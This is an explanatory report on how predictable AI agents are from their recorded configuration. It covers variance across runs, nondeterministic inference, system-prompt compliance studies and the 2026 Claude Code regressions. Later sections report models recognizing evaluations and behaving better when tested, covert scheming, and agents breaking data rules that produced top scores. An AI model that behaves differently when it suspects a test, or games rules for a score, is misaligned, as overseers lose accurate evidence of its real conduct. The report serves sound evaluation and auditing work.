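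| Information given to the agent | Average score | Completed runs that were not genuine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | −0.713 | 92.2% |
| Plus the name of the right specialist model | −0.516 | 84.4% |
| Plus how to load and call it | −0.380 | 65.9% |
| Plus a full recipe for the task | 0.753 | 0% |

With the full recipe, every completed run matched the specialist's score, regardless of the time limit. Run-to-run variation therefore depended heavily on how much the instructions left the agent to work out, and someone with a record containing that recipe could have predicted the score almost perfectly.

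The ranking of the settings was not the same for every model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more on all three tasks than the information did. A deployer could not infer from the Qwen results which entries in its own record matter most.

Asking agents to check their work had the smallest average effect of the five. The strongest prompt told the agent not to submit unless its own verification was convincing. Another language model read the trajectories and classified how each agent had checked its answer. Agents compared their results with some reference in 19% of runs without any instruction to verify, and in 22% under the strongest instruction. In about three quarters of runs, they checked only that the answer had the right format.

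The researchers then gave two of the models a tool that scored a draft answer against the correct solution. The share of runs that checked against a reference roughly tripled at every level of instruction. Calls to the tool itself account for some of that increase, and few real deployments could offer a tool that already has the right answer. Even so, a policy file that tells the payments agent to double-check bank details is weak evidence that it does so, and a tool for looking up verified account numbers is better evidence. Step-3.7-Flash, one of the two models, never called the scoring tool in 35% to 49% of runs, depending on the task, so an auditor would still need the action log to see whether an agent used its tool.

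### What the 54% depends on

The headline figure depends on which configurations the researchers chose to compare, so it does not show that configuration determines 46% of what an agent does in general. If version B of the payments agent had scored 70, 80 and 90, the two versions' averages would be 70 and 80, with a variance of 50, or about 17 after the correction. The run-to-run share would rise from 37.5% to 86%, although each version would be exactly as repeatable as before.

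Published comparisons also differ in how far apart their systems are. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated trading company, and the best model finished with nine times the average net worth of the worst. Other things being equal, a gap that wide lowers the run-to-run share. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) compared much more similar systems, running three coding agents on two models, 52 times per pairing, to improve a program that predicts late flights. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, while the averages of all six pairings fell within a range of 0.0095. Applying the formula above to their published averages and standard deviations puts about 91% of the variance within pairings.

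The 432 configurations included some that nobody would deploy, such as a small model given five minutes and no information. A manufacturer choosing between two sensible versions of a payments agent might well find a share closer to 91% than to 54%.

Some studies use the same arithmetic to measure something else. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups runs by the question the agent was answering, so the variance between groups measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave each agent the same data sets three times and recorded whether it reached a positive conclusion. Repeated runs accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance for three models, and the rest came from differences between data sets. These figures can be substituted for one another only if the groups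 are comparable.

Behavior can also be very predictable when most of the variance is between runs of the same configuration. On the astronomy questions, 93% of the variance among genuine attempts lay within configurations, yet 99.8% of runs made the same mistake of using the weaker specialist. Average accuracy was 68.5%, while the language model alone would have scored 96.7%. The mistake added almost nothing to the variance because almost every run made it, whatever the configuration.

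The measure is close to useless for rule-breaking. Suppose one configuration never breaks the rule about changed bank details and another breaks it in 4% of tasks. If each task is scored 0 or 1, the variance between the two configurations is 0.0004 and the total variance is 0.0196. By this measure, 98% of the variation is run-to-run noise, even though the choice of configuration decides whether the rule is ever broken. Wiedmann and colleagues measured scores on scientific tasks and did not set out to test rule-following, so their 54% is little evidence of how far a record can predict violations.

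Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did check for violations. Their task allowed agents to train only on certain data and required each prediction to depend only on the flight in question. Ten of 312 runs broke one of these rules, with between zero and five violating runs among the 52 for each pairing of agent and model. The ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so keeping the best of several runs would have tended to select violations. Four of the five runs that trained on forbidden data paired the agent Hermes with the model GLM-5.3 Flash. This hints that the tendency belongs to particular configurations, but five cases are too few to establish this.

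### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Average scores can hide most of the variation in individual tasks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents try to fix. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on every problem. A single combination's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. They calculated that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

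Results on individual problems were much less stable than a spread of a few points suggests. One combination solved 34.4% of problems on an average run. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. So on 37.4% of the problems, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast between a stable overall score and varying results on individual tasks. They ran one configuration of a coding agent five times on 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent's overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

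The index could stay steady because the flips mostly cancel out. If the 16 unstable combinations flip independently, their published pass counts imply that the number of passes typically varies by about two from run to run. Two passes out of 32 is about 6 percentage points, and the formal checks make up one sixth of the index, so the index moves by about one point. A stable index is reassuring to someone choosing which agent to buy, but it doesn't help an investigator explain why one task failed, since a rerun of that task might well succeed.

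### Why a temperature of zero does not fix the output

When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, success rates still varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. One model also did much worse in one of the harnesses, solving 20.4% of problems instead of 31.4%.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store the numbers inside a model to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

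A token's score depends on many sums of this kind, often with thousands of terms. To save time, a GPU can split a long sum into pieces, compute them in parallel and then combine the results. How it splits the sum depends on the batch, the group of requests the server is processing together. When the batch is small, the software may split each sum into more pieces to keep the whole chip busy. The order of addition in one customer's request can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server at that moment.

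Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that identical requests can get different outputs because the server processes them in batches of varying size, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, even on a GPU, but multiplying one row alone gives a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but each customer sees only their own.

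These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. If the payments agent's highest-scoring continuation leads by 2, as in the earlier example, rounding will not reverse the order. But a long output has many points where a near tie can occur. Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different context, and the later differences can be large.

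To see how often this happens, the company asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It received 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

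That difference is harmless, but others can change the result because an agent acts on what it writes. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to add a method to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the agent's reasoning were the same in both runs. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

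Rounding is only one source of variation for an agent. Tools can return different results, and web pages can change. Wiedmann and colleagues also set a limit on elapsed time, so a slow server left an agent with less time to work. They could measure how much each source contributes by rerunning a few configurations with the numerical differences removed and the random draws fixed. Any remaining variation would have to come from the tools, the network or the clock.

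### Exact replay and its cost

Engineers can remove the numerical differences by making the order of addition independent of the batch, a property called batch invariance. For example, the software can always split a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With batch invariance, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical.

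The batch-invariant method slows generation. Generating 1,000 short answers on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the method to SGLang, a popular open-source serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also let users fix the seed for the random draws, so the same request gives the same answer even at temperatures above zero. A deployer can therefore get repeatable outputs without setting the temperature to zero, which may affect the quality of the agent's work.

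The slowdown was harder to justify when a server handled many customers at once. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single request that needed deterministic output to ten ordinary ones forced the whole group onto the slower software and cut total throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people used deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification. By November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had made outputs independent of the batch while taking only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of two common serving programs. A deployer that runs its own model could now reasonably use this method for every request, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer it.

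Exact replay requires a detailed record. Outputs from Detent match only if the model, the serving software, the type and number of GPUs and a set of tuning values are all the same. For the payments agent, the record would also need the seed, the full context at each step and the result of every tool call, since the order database may return something different next month. Exact replay is harder on hosted services because providers can change their servers without telling customers.

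If the record contained all this, an investigator could feed the logged context back into the model and check whether it produces the logged decision, token for token. A match would be strong evidence that the log is genuine and that the recorded configuration was the one in use. But the investigator would not learn from it how often the agent makes that decision when the supplier's email is worded slightly differently.

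### A stable distribution

For most governance questions, an auditor needs only the probabilities of different outputs to stay the same, so that failure rates measured in March still hold in May. Tests by Xin and colleagues show that this can be true of a system even when its exact outputs can't be reproduced. A Qwen model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load, using the standard software at a temperature of zero. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

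The final answer changed on 33 of the problems, or 2.5%. If each problem had been a decision about paying a different supplier, the average would have looked steady, but the outcome for 33 suppliers would have depended on how busy the server was.

A deployer also can't assume that the distribution of results will stay the same when the hardware changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, even at a temperature of zero, a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so an early rounding difference has more steps over which to grow. An auditor who sees a new hardware type in the record has reason to repeat at least part of the test.

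Conversely, an agent can be perfectly replayable and still fail often. Suppose the payments agent always gives the same response to the same email, and 2% of the emails it receives lead it to skip the confirmation. The failure would recur every time the agent was rerun on one of those emails and would never appear when it was rerun on any of the others.

### Rare failures over many tasks

A failure rate of 2% looks low on a test report, but a deployed agent handles many tasks. If each task fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one failure in $n$ tasks is

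$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ tasks succeed. With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 87%. That chance passes 50% at the 35th task. An agent that pays 100 invoices a week will therefore probably skip a confirmation in the first week.

The same formula shows that a few test runs can easily miss rare behavior. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the data rules in five of its 52 runs (9.6%). If that is its true rate, a team that ran it three times would see no violation 74% of the time, so three clean runs are too few to support a claim of safety.

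Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 2% of suppliers write emails that always lead the agent to skip the confirmation, and that the other 98% never do. For 100 invoices from 100 randomly chosen suppliers, the chance of at least one failure is still 87%. If all 100 invoices come from one randomly chosen supplier, the average failure rate is the same, but the chance of any failure is only 2%, and when it happens all 100 payments go out unconfirmed.

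A tester can tell the two situations apart by running many different emails several times each. If the same few emails fail every time, the cause is what those suppliers wrote, and the manufacturer can look for a pattern in the wording. If many emails fail occasionally, as with the 16 unstable combinations in AgentLens, rewriting the instructions for particular suppliers would probably not help much. A limit in the payment software, such as a hold on the first payment to any new account, would work in both cases.

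## How far a system prompt binds: agents replying in online forums

An investigator who finds the payments agent's rule about changed bank details knows what the manufacturer told the agent to do, but still has to find out how reliably agents follow such rules and what decides their behavior where the instructions leave them a choice. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) studied both questions in *Toward Agentic Governance*, using agents that respond to criticism in online forums.

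The researchers collected about 71,000 pairs of a forum post and a reply challenging it, from nine communities on Reddit and on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. In most of the experiments, the model played the author of the post and could answer the challenge, acknowledge it briefly or decline to respond. They changed one deployment choice at a time and measured how often the model declined.

### Model version and harness

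The largest differences were between models from different providers. With no policy in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 51.5% of challenges and Llama 3.1 8B declined none. But these two models also differed in harness and size. Claude ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Llama had no such harness. Llama has 8 billion weights, and the researchers estimate that Claude has well over 200 billion.

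The study's headline result compares two versions of Claude in r/buildapc, a Reddit community about assembling computers. Claude Code declined 32% of challenges when called with the alias `opus`, which then pointed to Opus 4.6, and 7% when Opus 4.7 was specified. The 32% comes from only 40 replies and has a margin of error of 15 points, while the 7% comes from 1,000 replies. The two rates probably do differ, since even the low end of that margin, 17%, is well above 7%.

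There is much less evidence that the model version caused the 25-point gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 2.5 points to the version, 12.5 to the harness and 10 to Claude Code's default system prompt. But they also say the harness and prompt were identical in both setups, so neither could cause a gap unless it affected the two versions differently. Removing the harness barely changed Opus 4.7's decline rate in this community, which was 8% without it. Separating the causes would require running both versions with and without the harness on the same posts. Reliably detecting a 2.5-point difference from a base of 7% would take about 1,900 replies per version.

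The comparison between two OpenAI versions is better evidence. Without a harness, GPT-5.5 declined 40.5% of challenges and GPT-5.4 declined 12.6%, with margins of error under 2 points. The gap was 50 points in r/Showerthoughts but 3 in r/buildapc, so a deployer who checked one community could misjudge the effect of an upgrade. The prompt asked what the original poster would likely write back, so part of the gap may reflect different predictions about forum users. Zhang and colleagues present the same 27.9-point gap as a replication in another experiment, but that experiment had about 500 replies per version, too few for the margins they report, so the two results probably come from the same data.

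The harness can also record decisions that no model made. When the researchers ran more than four copies of Claude Code at once, the service rejected many requests, and their software recorded the error messages as refusals to respond. They noticed and reran the experiment with one or two copies at a time. An entry such as "agent declined" in a deployer's log could result from the same mistake.

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of harness and model in a much larger sample, 64,380 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The runs cover 126 combinations of a model and a harness (the paper's term is "framework"). Three of the models were each used in six to eight harnesses, and one harness was used with 33 models. The paper groups agents with similar working styles and compares how much of the variation in their behavior the harness and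 the model each explain. The harness explained more in 44 of 63 comparisons, but among agents that explored the code at length, the model explained more in 12 of 18.

The 63 results come from nine measures of behavior applied to seven combinations of model and working style, so they are not independent. Each harness also bundles tools, workflow and system prompt, so we can't tell from the study which part matters. The three models shared between harnesses date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a record that names only the model.

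Ma and colleagues also give auditors a reason for caution when comparing logs from different agents. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to solve the problem in 47 combinations and less likely in 48 others. The harness explained 64% of the differences in how run length related to success, compared with 10% for the model family. Randomly shuffled harness labels would explain about 33% on average, and the harness clearly beat chance on only 7 of the 13 measures tested this way.

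### An order and a permission

To test instructions directly, Zhang and colleagues ended the prompt with a policy. One was an order: "Decline to respond to this challenge." Another told the model to answer substantive challenges and said that it "may decline" those that were off-topic, dismissable or in bad faith. These are the shares of challenges that each model declined:

| Model | No policy | Order to decline | Permission to decline some |
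|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 51.5% | 93.5% | 66.5% |
| Codex | 12.3% | 100% | 40.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2% | 100% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 100% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.9% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 94.2% | 0.0% |

The order had a large effect on every model, but Claude still replied to 13 of 200 challenges that it should have ignored. Some of the apparent violations are measurement errors. The researchers read ten of Llama's, and five were refusals with an explanation, which their software had counted as answers. The opposite orders, to always acknowledge or always answer, reduced the decline rate to zero in all six models.

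Agents were probably more likely to follow the policy because it came at the end of the prompt, after the post and the challenge, and the prompt contained little else. The payments agent reads its policy file first, then perhaps dozens of emails and tool results before it decides, so these figures may overstate how well agents follow standing instructions.

When the policy permitted declining, decline rates ranged from 0% to 66.5%. Llama's 0% broke no rule, because the policy only allowed it to decline, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a failure to follow the policy. Similarly, if the manufacturer's rule said that the agent "may consult finance if a change of bank details looks suspicious", an investigator could not call any unconfirmed payment a violation. The record would show only that the manufacturer had left the decision to the model.

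### What the template leaves open

In another experiment, the researchers kept the posts the same and changed only the name of the community in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 42.7% of challenges when the prompt named Moltbook's AI community and 97.7% when it named r/Showerthoughts. The rate ranged from 9.7% to 75.0% for gpt-oss-20B and from 0.4% to 27.6% for Codex.

The community's name mattered because the prompt told the model to respond as a typical member of that community would, and to decline if that was typical there. The models followed this instruction but differed in what they treated as typical of each community. A deployer who archived this template without the inserted names could not forecast the agent's behavior to within 50 points. The rest of the prompt matters too. When this template named r/buildapc, Opus 4.7 declined 96.9% of challenges, compared with 7% in the version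 comparison, which used different posts and another prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents respond differently when a challenge is publicly visible. All five setups with closed-weight models declined visible challenges more often than hidden ones, by 4 to 31 points. Two of the four open-weight models declined hidden challenges more often, and the other two showed almost no difference. But the published prompts don't mention an audience. In the "hidden" condition, the researchers removed the challenge and told the model to respond to whatever the other user might have written, so the experiment measures how models handle a comment they cannot read. A test of visibility would keep the challenge in both conditions and change only a sentence about who could see it.

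The contrast between open and closed models is also hard to interpret, because the open models had between 7 and about 20 billion weights and the closed Claude models probably had at least ten times as many. The same experiment has better evidence of a harness effect. With the challenge included, Opus 4.7 declined 51.3% of the time in Claude Code and 40.5% outside it. With the challenge removed, it declined 20.0% of the time in Claude Code and 35.4% outside it. The harness raised the rate in one case and lowered it in the other, so a deployer can't correct for a change of harness by adding a fixed number of points.

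### Conflicting instructions

The forum prompts contained one policy and nothing that contradicted it. Real agents receive instructions from several sources, and deployers generally expect the system prompt to override the rest. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that no code enforces this precedence. Models learn it during training and can fail to apply it.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalizing a field name. They kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, message role and label. The first instruction won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, every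 Qwen model usually followed the later message, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models usually followed the policy.

When the task was to choose a tool or a file, every model tested followed the policy more often when it came in a labeled user message than when it came in the system role. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict, so an investigator reading the agent's output would rarely learn that it had faced one. The investigator would need the full context, in its original order.

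Those conflicts were arbitrary, with nothing at stake, and some of the models were very small. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found no common pattern among eight models in conflicts over format and style. Some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and others were unaffected by which of the two gave the instruction.

The best current models follow system prompt rules much more reliably. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on user requests that conflicted with a rule in the system prompt. The models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%.

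Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models obeyed a ban on a particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time, so a deployer who wants an agent to use no tools should remove them. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When McCauley and colleagues also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score fell to 85.0%. But a reply then had to both follow the rule and use that exact refusal to pass, so the models may not have broken the rule any more often.

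### Many rules at once

Instructions can also fail without any conflict, simply because there are too many of them. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in system prompts that people had written for real assistants. When they added up to 20 rules to a game's prompt, the pass rates of early 2025 models fell toward zero. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, repeated the exercise with newer models, which had to write a short essay while following rules about length, structure, and required or forbidden words. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule, each based on 160 attempts:

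| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Part of this decline is expected, because a longer list gives a model more chances to break a rule. With ten rules, 93.8% of Sonnet 5's essays followed them all. If it broke each rule independently, that would imply 99.4% compliance per rule, and about 77% of essays would follow all 40. Only 23.8% did, so Sonnet 5 also followed individual rules less reliably when the list was longer. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

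Most of these rules concerned single words, and a policy file rarely contains 80 such rules. But prompts from real applications are difficult too. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, including the 2025 benchmark AgentIF, in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of instructions taken from agent applications. Compliance reports can also be misleading. In experiments by Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov cites, models were given ten instructions at once. A language model judged that 65.7% of replies followed all ten, while a program that checked the same requirements found that 21.3% did.

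An agent can often fail to follow even a single simple rule. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most with a policy file that required the agent to begin every function with a tracking comment. He logged a hash of the file for each session to confirm which instructions were in place. Without the file, the agent never added the comment. When the file was present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to between 60% and 68% of functions, whether the file had 25 lines or 500. Compliance varied much more by task, from 45% when the agent reorganized existing code to 84% when it built a button. It also tended to fall as a session went on.

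Moving the rule within the file made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file that banned such comments. This differs from what Laddha and colleagues found, perhaps because Sonnet 4.6 handles conflicts better than the models they tested, or because the ban was general and did not mention the tracking comment. An auditor could have used McMillan's matching hashes to prove that the rule was loaded in every session, but the agent ignored it about a third of the time.

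### Rewording an instruction

When a deployer rewords a prompt without meaning to change what it requires, the effect seems to depend on the behavior. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports 80 runs in which two small models worked without a set goal under reworded versions of the same prompts. Both kept their general habits, such as whether they produced files. But one model went from probing the limits of its environment in about three turns per run to almost none.

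Other tests found little change. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), rewording 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the decisions of four models. Rephrasing the rules for using tools in *KairosAgent* (2026), a forecasting system, changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

As with repeated runs, an average can stay steady while many individual decisions change. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then repeated the labeling with three paraphrases of the system prompt. Between 11% and 16% of the labels changed. Some would probably have changed on a rerun with the original prompt, so the experiment needed one for comparison. The same problem affects a result that Kutomanov cites. GPT-5's score dropped by 18.3% when it had to succeed on several close variants of each task, but run-to-run variation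 alone would lower that score.

These results mean that a deployer who edits the sentence about changed bank details should rerun the tests of that rule with both the old and new wording. They don't justify treating every rewording as a new agent.

### Agents that recognize a test

Tests differ from real use in wording and context, and models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or deployment. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open-weight judges would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading commercial models also did well above chance.

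Recognizing a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 showed awareness of being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. This figure counts only transcripts in which the model stated its suspicion.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the models' reasoning. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. The results may differ because the studies tested different behaviors, and there is more reason to hide a covert action than to change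 an ordinary answer.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. OpenAI reported that training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

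Suppose the payments agent skips the confirmation in 1% of cases where it recognizes a test and in 10% of all others. If it recognizes 60% of the test invoices, the measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%. In real use, where there is no test to recognize, the rate is 10%. A forecast based on the test report would predict fewer than half of the real violations, even though the report was accurate and even if the tested and deployed configurations were identical.

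Saving the test transcripts along with the score would let an auditor compare runs in which the agent mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, although this would miss cases where the agent recognized the test without saying so. The manufacturer could get better evidence by adding harmless test invoices to the agent's ordinary queue, using realistic senders and account numbers the manufacturer controls, and comparing the failure rate with that of the original test. If the agent skips the confirmation much more often in the live queue, the original result should not count as evidence of how it treats real suppliers.

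## When the running system differs from its record: Claude Code in spring 2026

If the payments agent skips more confirmations in its live queue than in testing, it may have recognized the tests, or it may have been running on something other than the configuration on file. Claude Code users had the second problem in spring 2026. From early March, some complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, although the models behind it had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

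| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high as the default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| A limit on the length of replies, in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

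The changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, so they could have affected a payments agent built with it. Customers who called Anthropic's API directly did not have these problems.

The timing made the causes hard to separate. A user who reopened an old session on April 1 could have encountered two of the problems at once, but a tester on April 12 would have found none. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

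### A new default

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Claude Code sends the setting with each request as a separate parameter, so it is not part of the weights, the prompt or the permissions. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users could switch back with a command, but most didn't. Anthropic restored the higher default after users complained.

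This was the easiest of the three changes to notice, because a message inside Claude Code announced it. But a record of weights, prompt and permissions would have been identical on March 3 and March 5. A settings file with no entry for effort would also have been identical, even though the default was "high" on the first date and "medium" on the second. A useful record therefore has to include the effort level that applied, even if the user didn't set it. Claude Code can export this level with other details about requests, according to *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's guide to its logging.

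### Missing reasoning

Claude Code re-sends its context with every request, as Anthropic's documentation describes. That context normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which lets the model see why it made its previous edits and tool calls. To save time and money, the API keeps a temporary copy of text it has already processed. After a long pause, that copy expires and the API has to process the full history again.

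On March 26, Anthropic tried to make this cheaper by dropping old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead had the API drop old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost its reasoning about that task.

For the payments agent, the missing text might be its conclusion that an account number looked wrong and that it should wait for the finance team. It would still have the supplier's email and the order record, but it might not reach the same conclusion again.

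The weights, prompt and permissions were the same before and after the bug appeared. A record of the harness version would have shown that an update had taken place, but not what it did. The saved conversation would have misled an investigator because it included reasoning that the model no longer received. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for this API feature, explains that the server removes the reasoning before the prompt reaches the model, while the customer's software keeps the full history. The API's response is better evidence because it lists how many turns of reasoning the server removed and how many tokens they contained. A deployer who saved those responses could have noticed that the server was removing reasoning on every turn instead of just once, as expected.

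Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and so did its staff in their daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. When it later asked two models to review the faulty code along with the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

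An action log could at least have shown that something had changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing first. The pattern fits the causes Anthropic identified, but she couldn't have determined from tool calls alone whether the reason was lower effort, lost reasoning or a different model.

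### A line that passed its tests

The third change was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote it because Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose. After weeks of internal testing in which no evaluation got worse, the company released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. It then ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

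A record of the prompt would have revealed this change only if it included the part that Anthropic supplies, which can vary. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), a blog post based on source code that Anthropic accidentally leaked, lists 29 components, many of which Claude Code includes only under certain conditions.

The leaked code, which predates the April 16 release, already contained the length limits word for word, but only in the prompt for Anthropic employees. That prompt also included a reminder that the model was writing for a person, while the prompt for everyone else included an instruction to be extra concise. Employees who used Claude Code in those weeks were therefore trying the limits in a different prompt from the one customers would have. This could help explain why testing missed the problem, since Anthropic says the limits caused it in combination with other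 prompt changes. But the company doesn't say which prompt its formal evaluations used.

The leaked code also casts doubt on a claim that Anthropic never fully removed the line. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions about verbosity still in the prompt after April 20. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which match an older instruction that ordinary users already had before April 16. Anthropic never said it had removed that older instruction. Copies of the complete prompt from April 15, 17 and 21 would have shown whether the newer line was fully removed.

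Anthropic has promised to evaluate every change to the Claude Code prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. These are internal checks, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ asked to be told when the system prompt changes, information a deployer could use directly.

### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the drop through ablation, which means removing part of a system and measuring what changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the method for any component of a coding agent. For a line $i$ of a prompt $P$, the effect is

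$$\Delta_i = S(P) - S(P \setminus i)$$

where $S(P)$ is the average score with the full prompt and $S(P \setminus i)$ is the average without that line. A negative result means that the line lowers the score. To test the rule about changed bank details, the manufacturer could run the same invoices with and without it and count unconfirmed payments. If the agent skipped confirmation 2% of the time with the rule and 40% without it, the rule would clearly matter.

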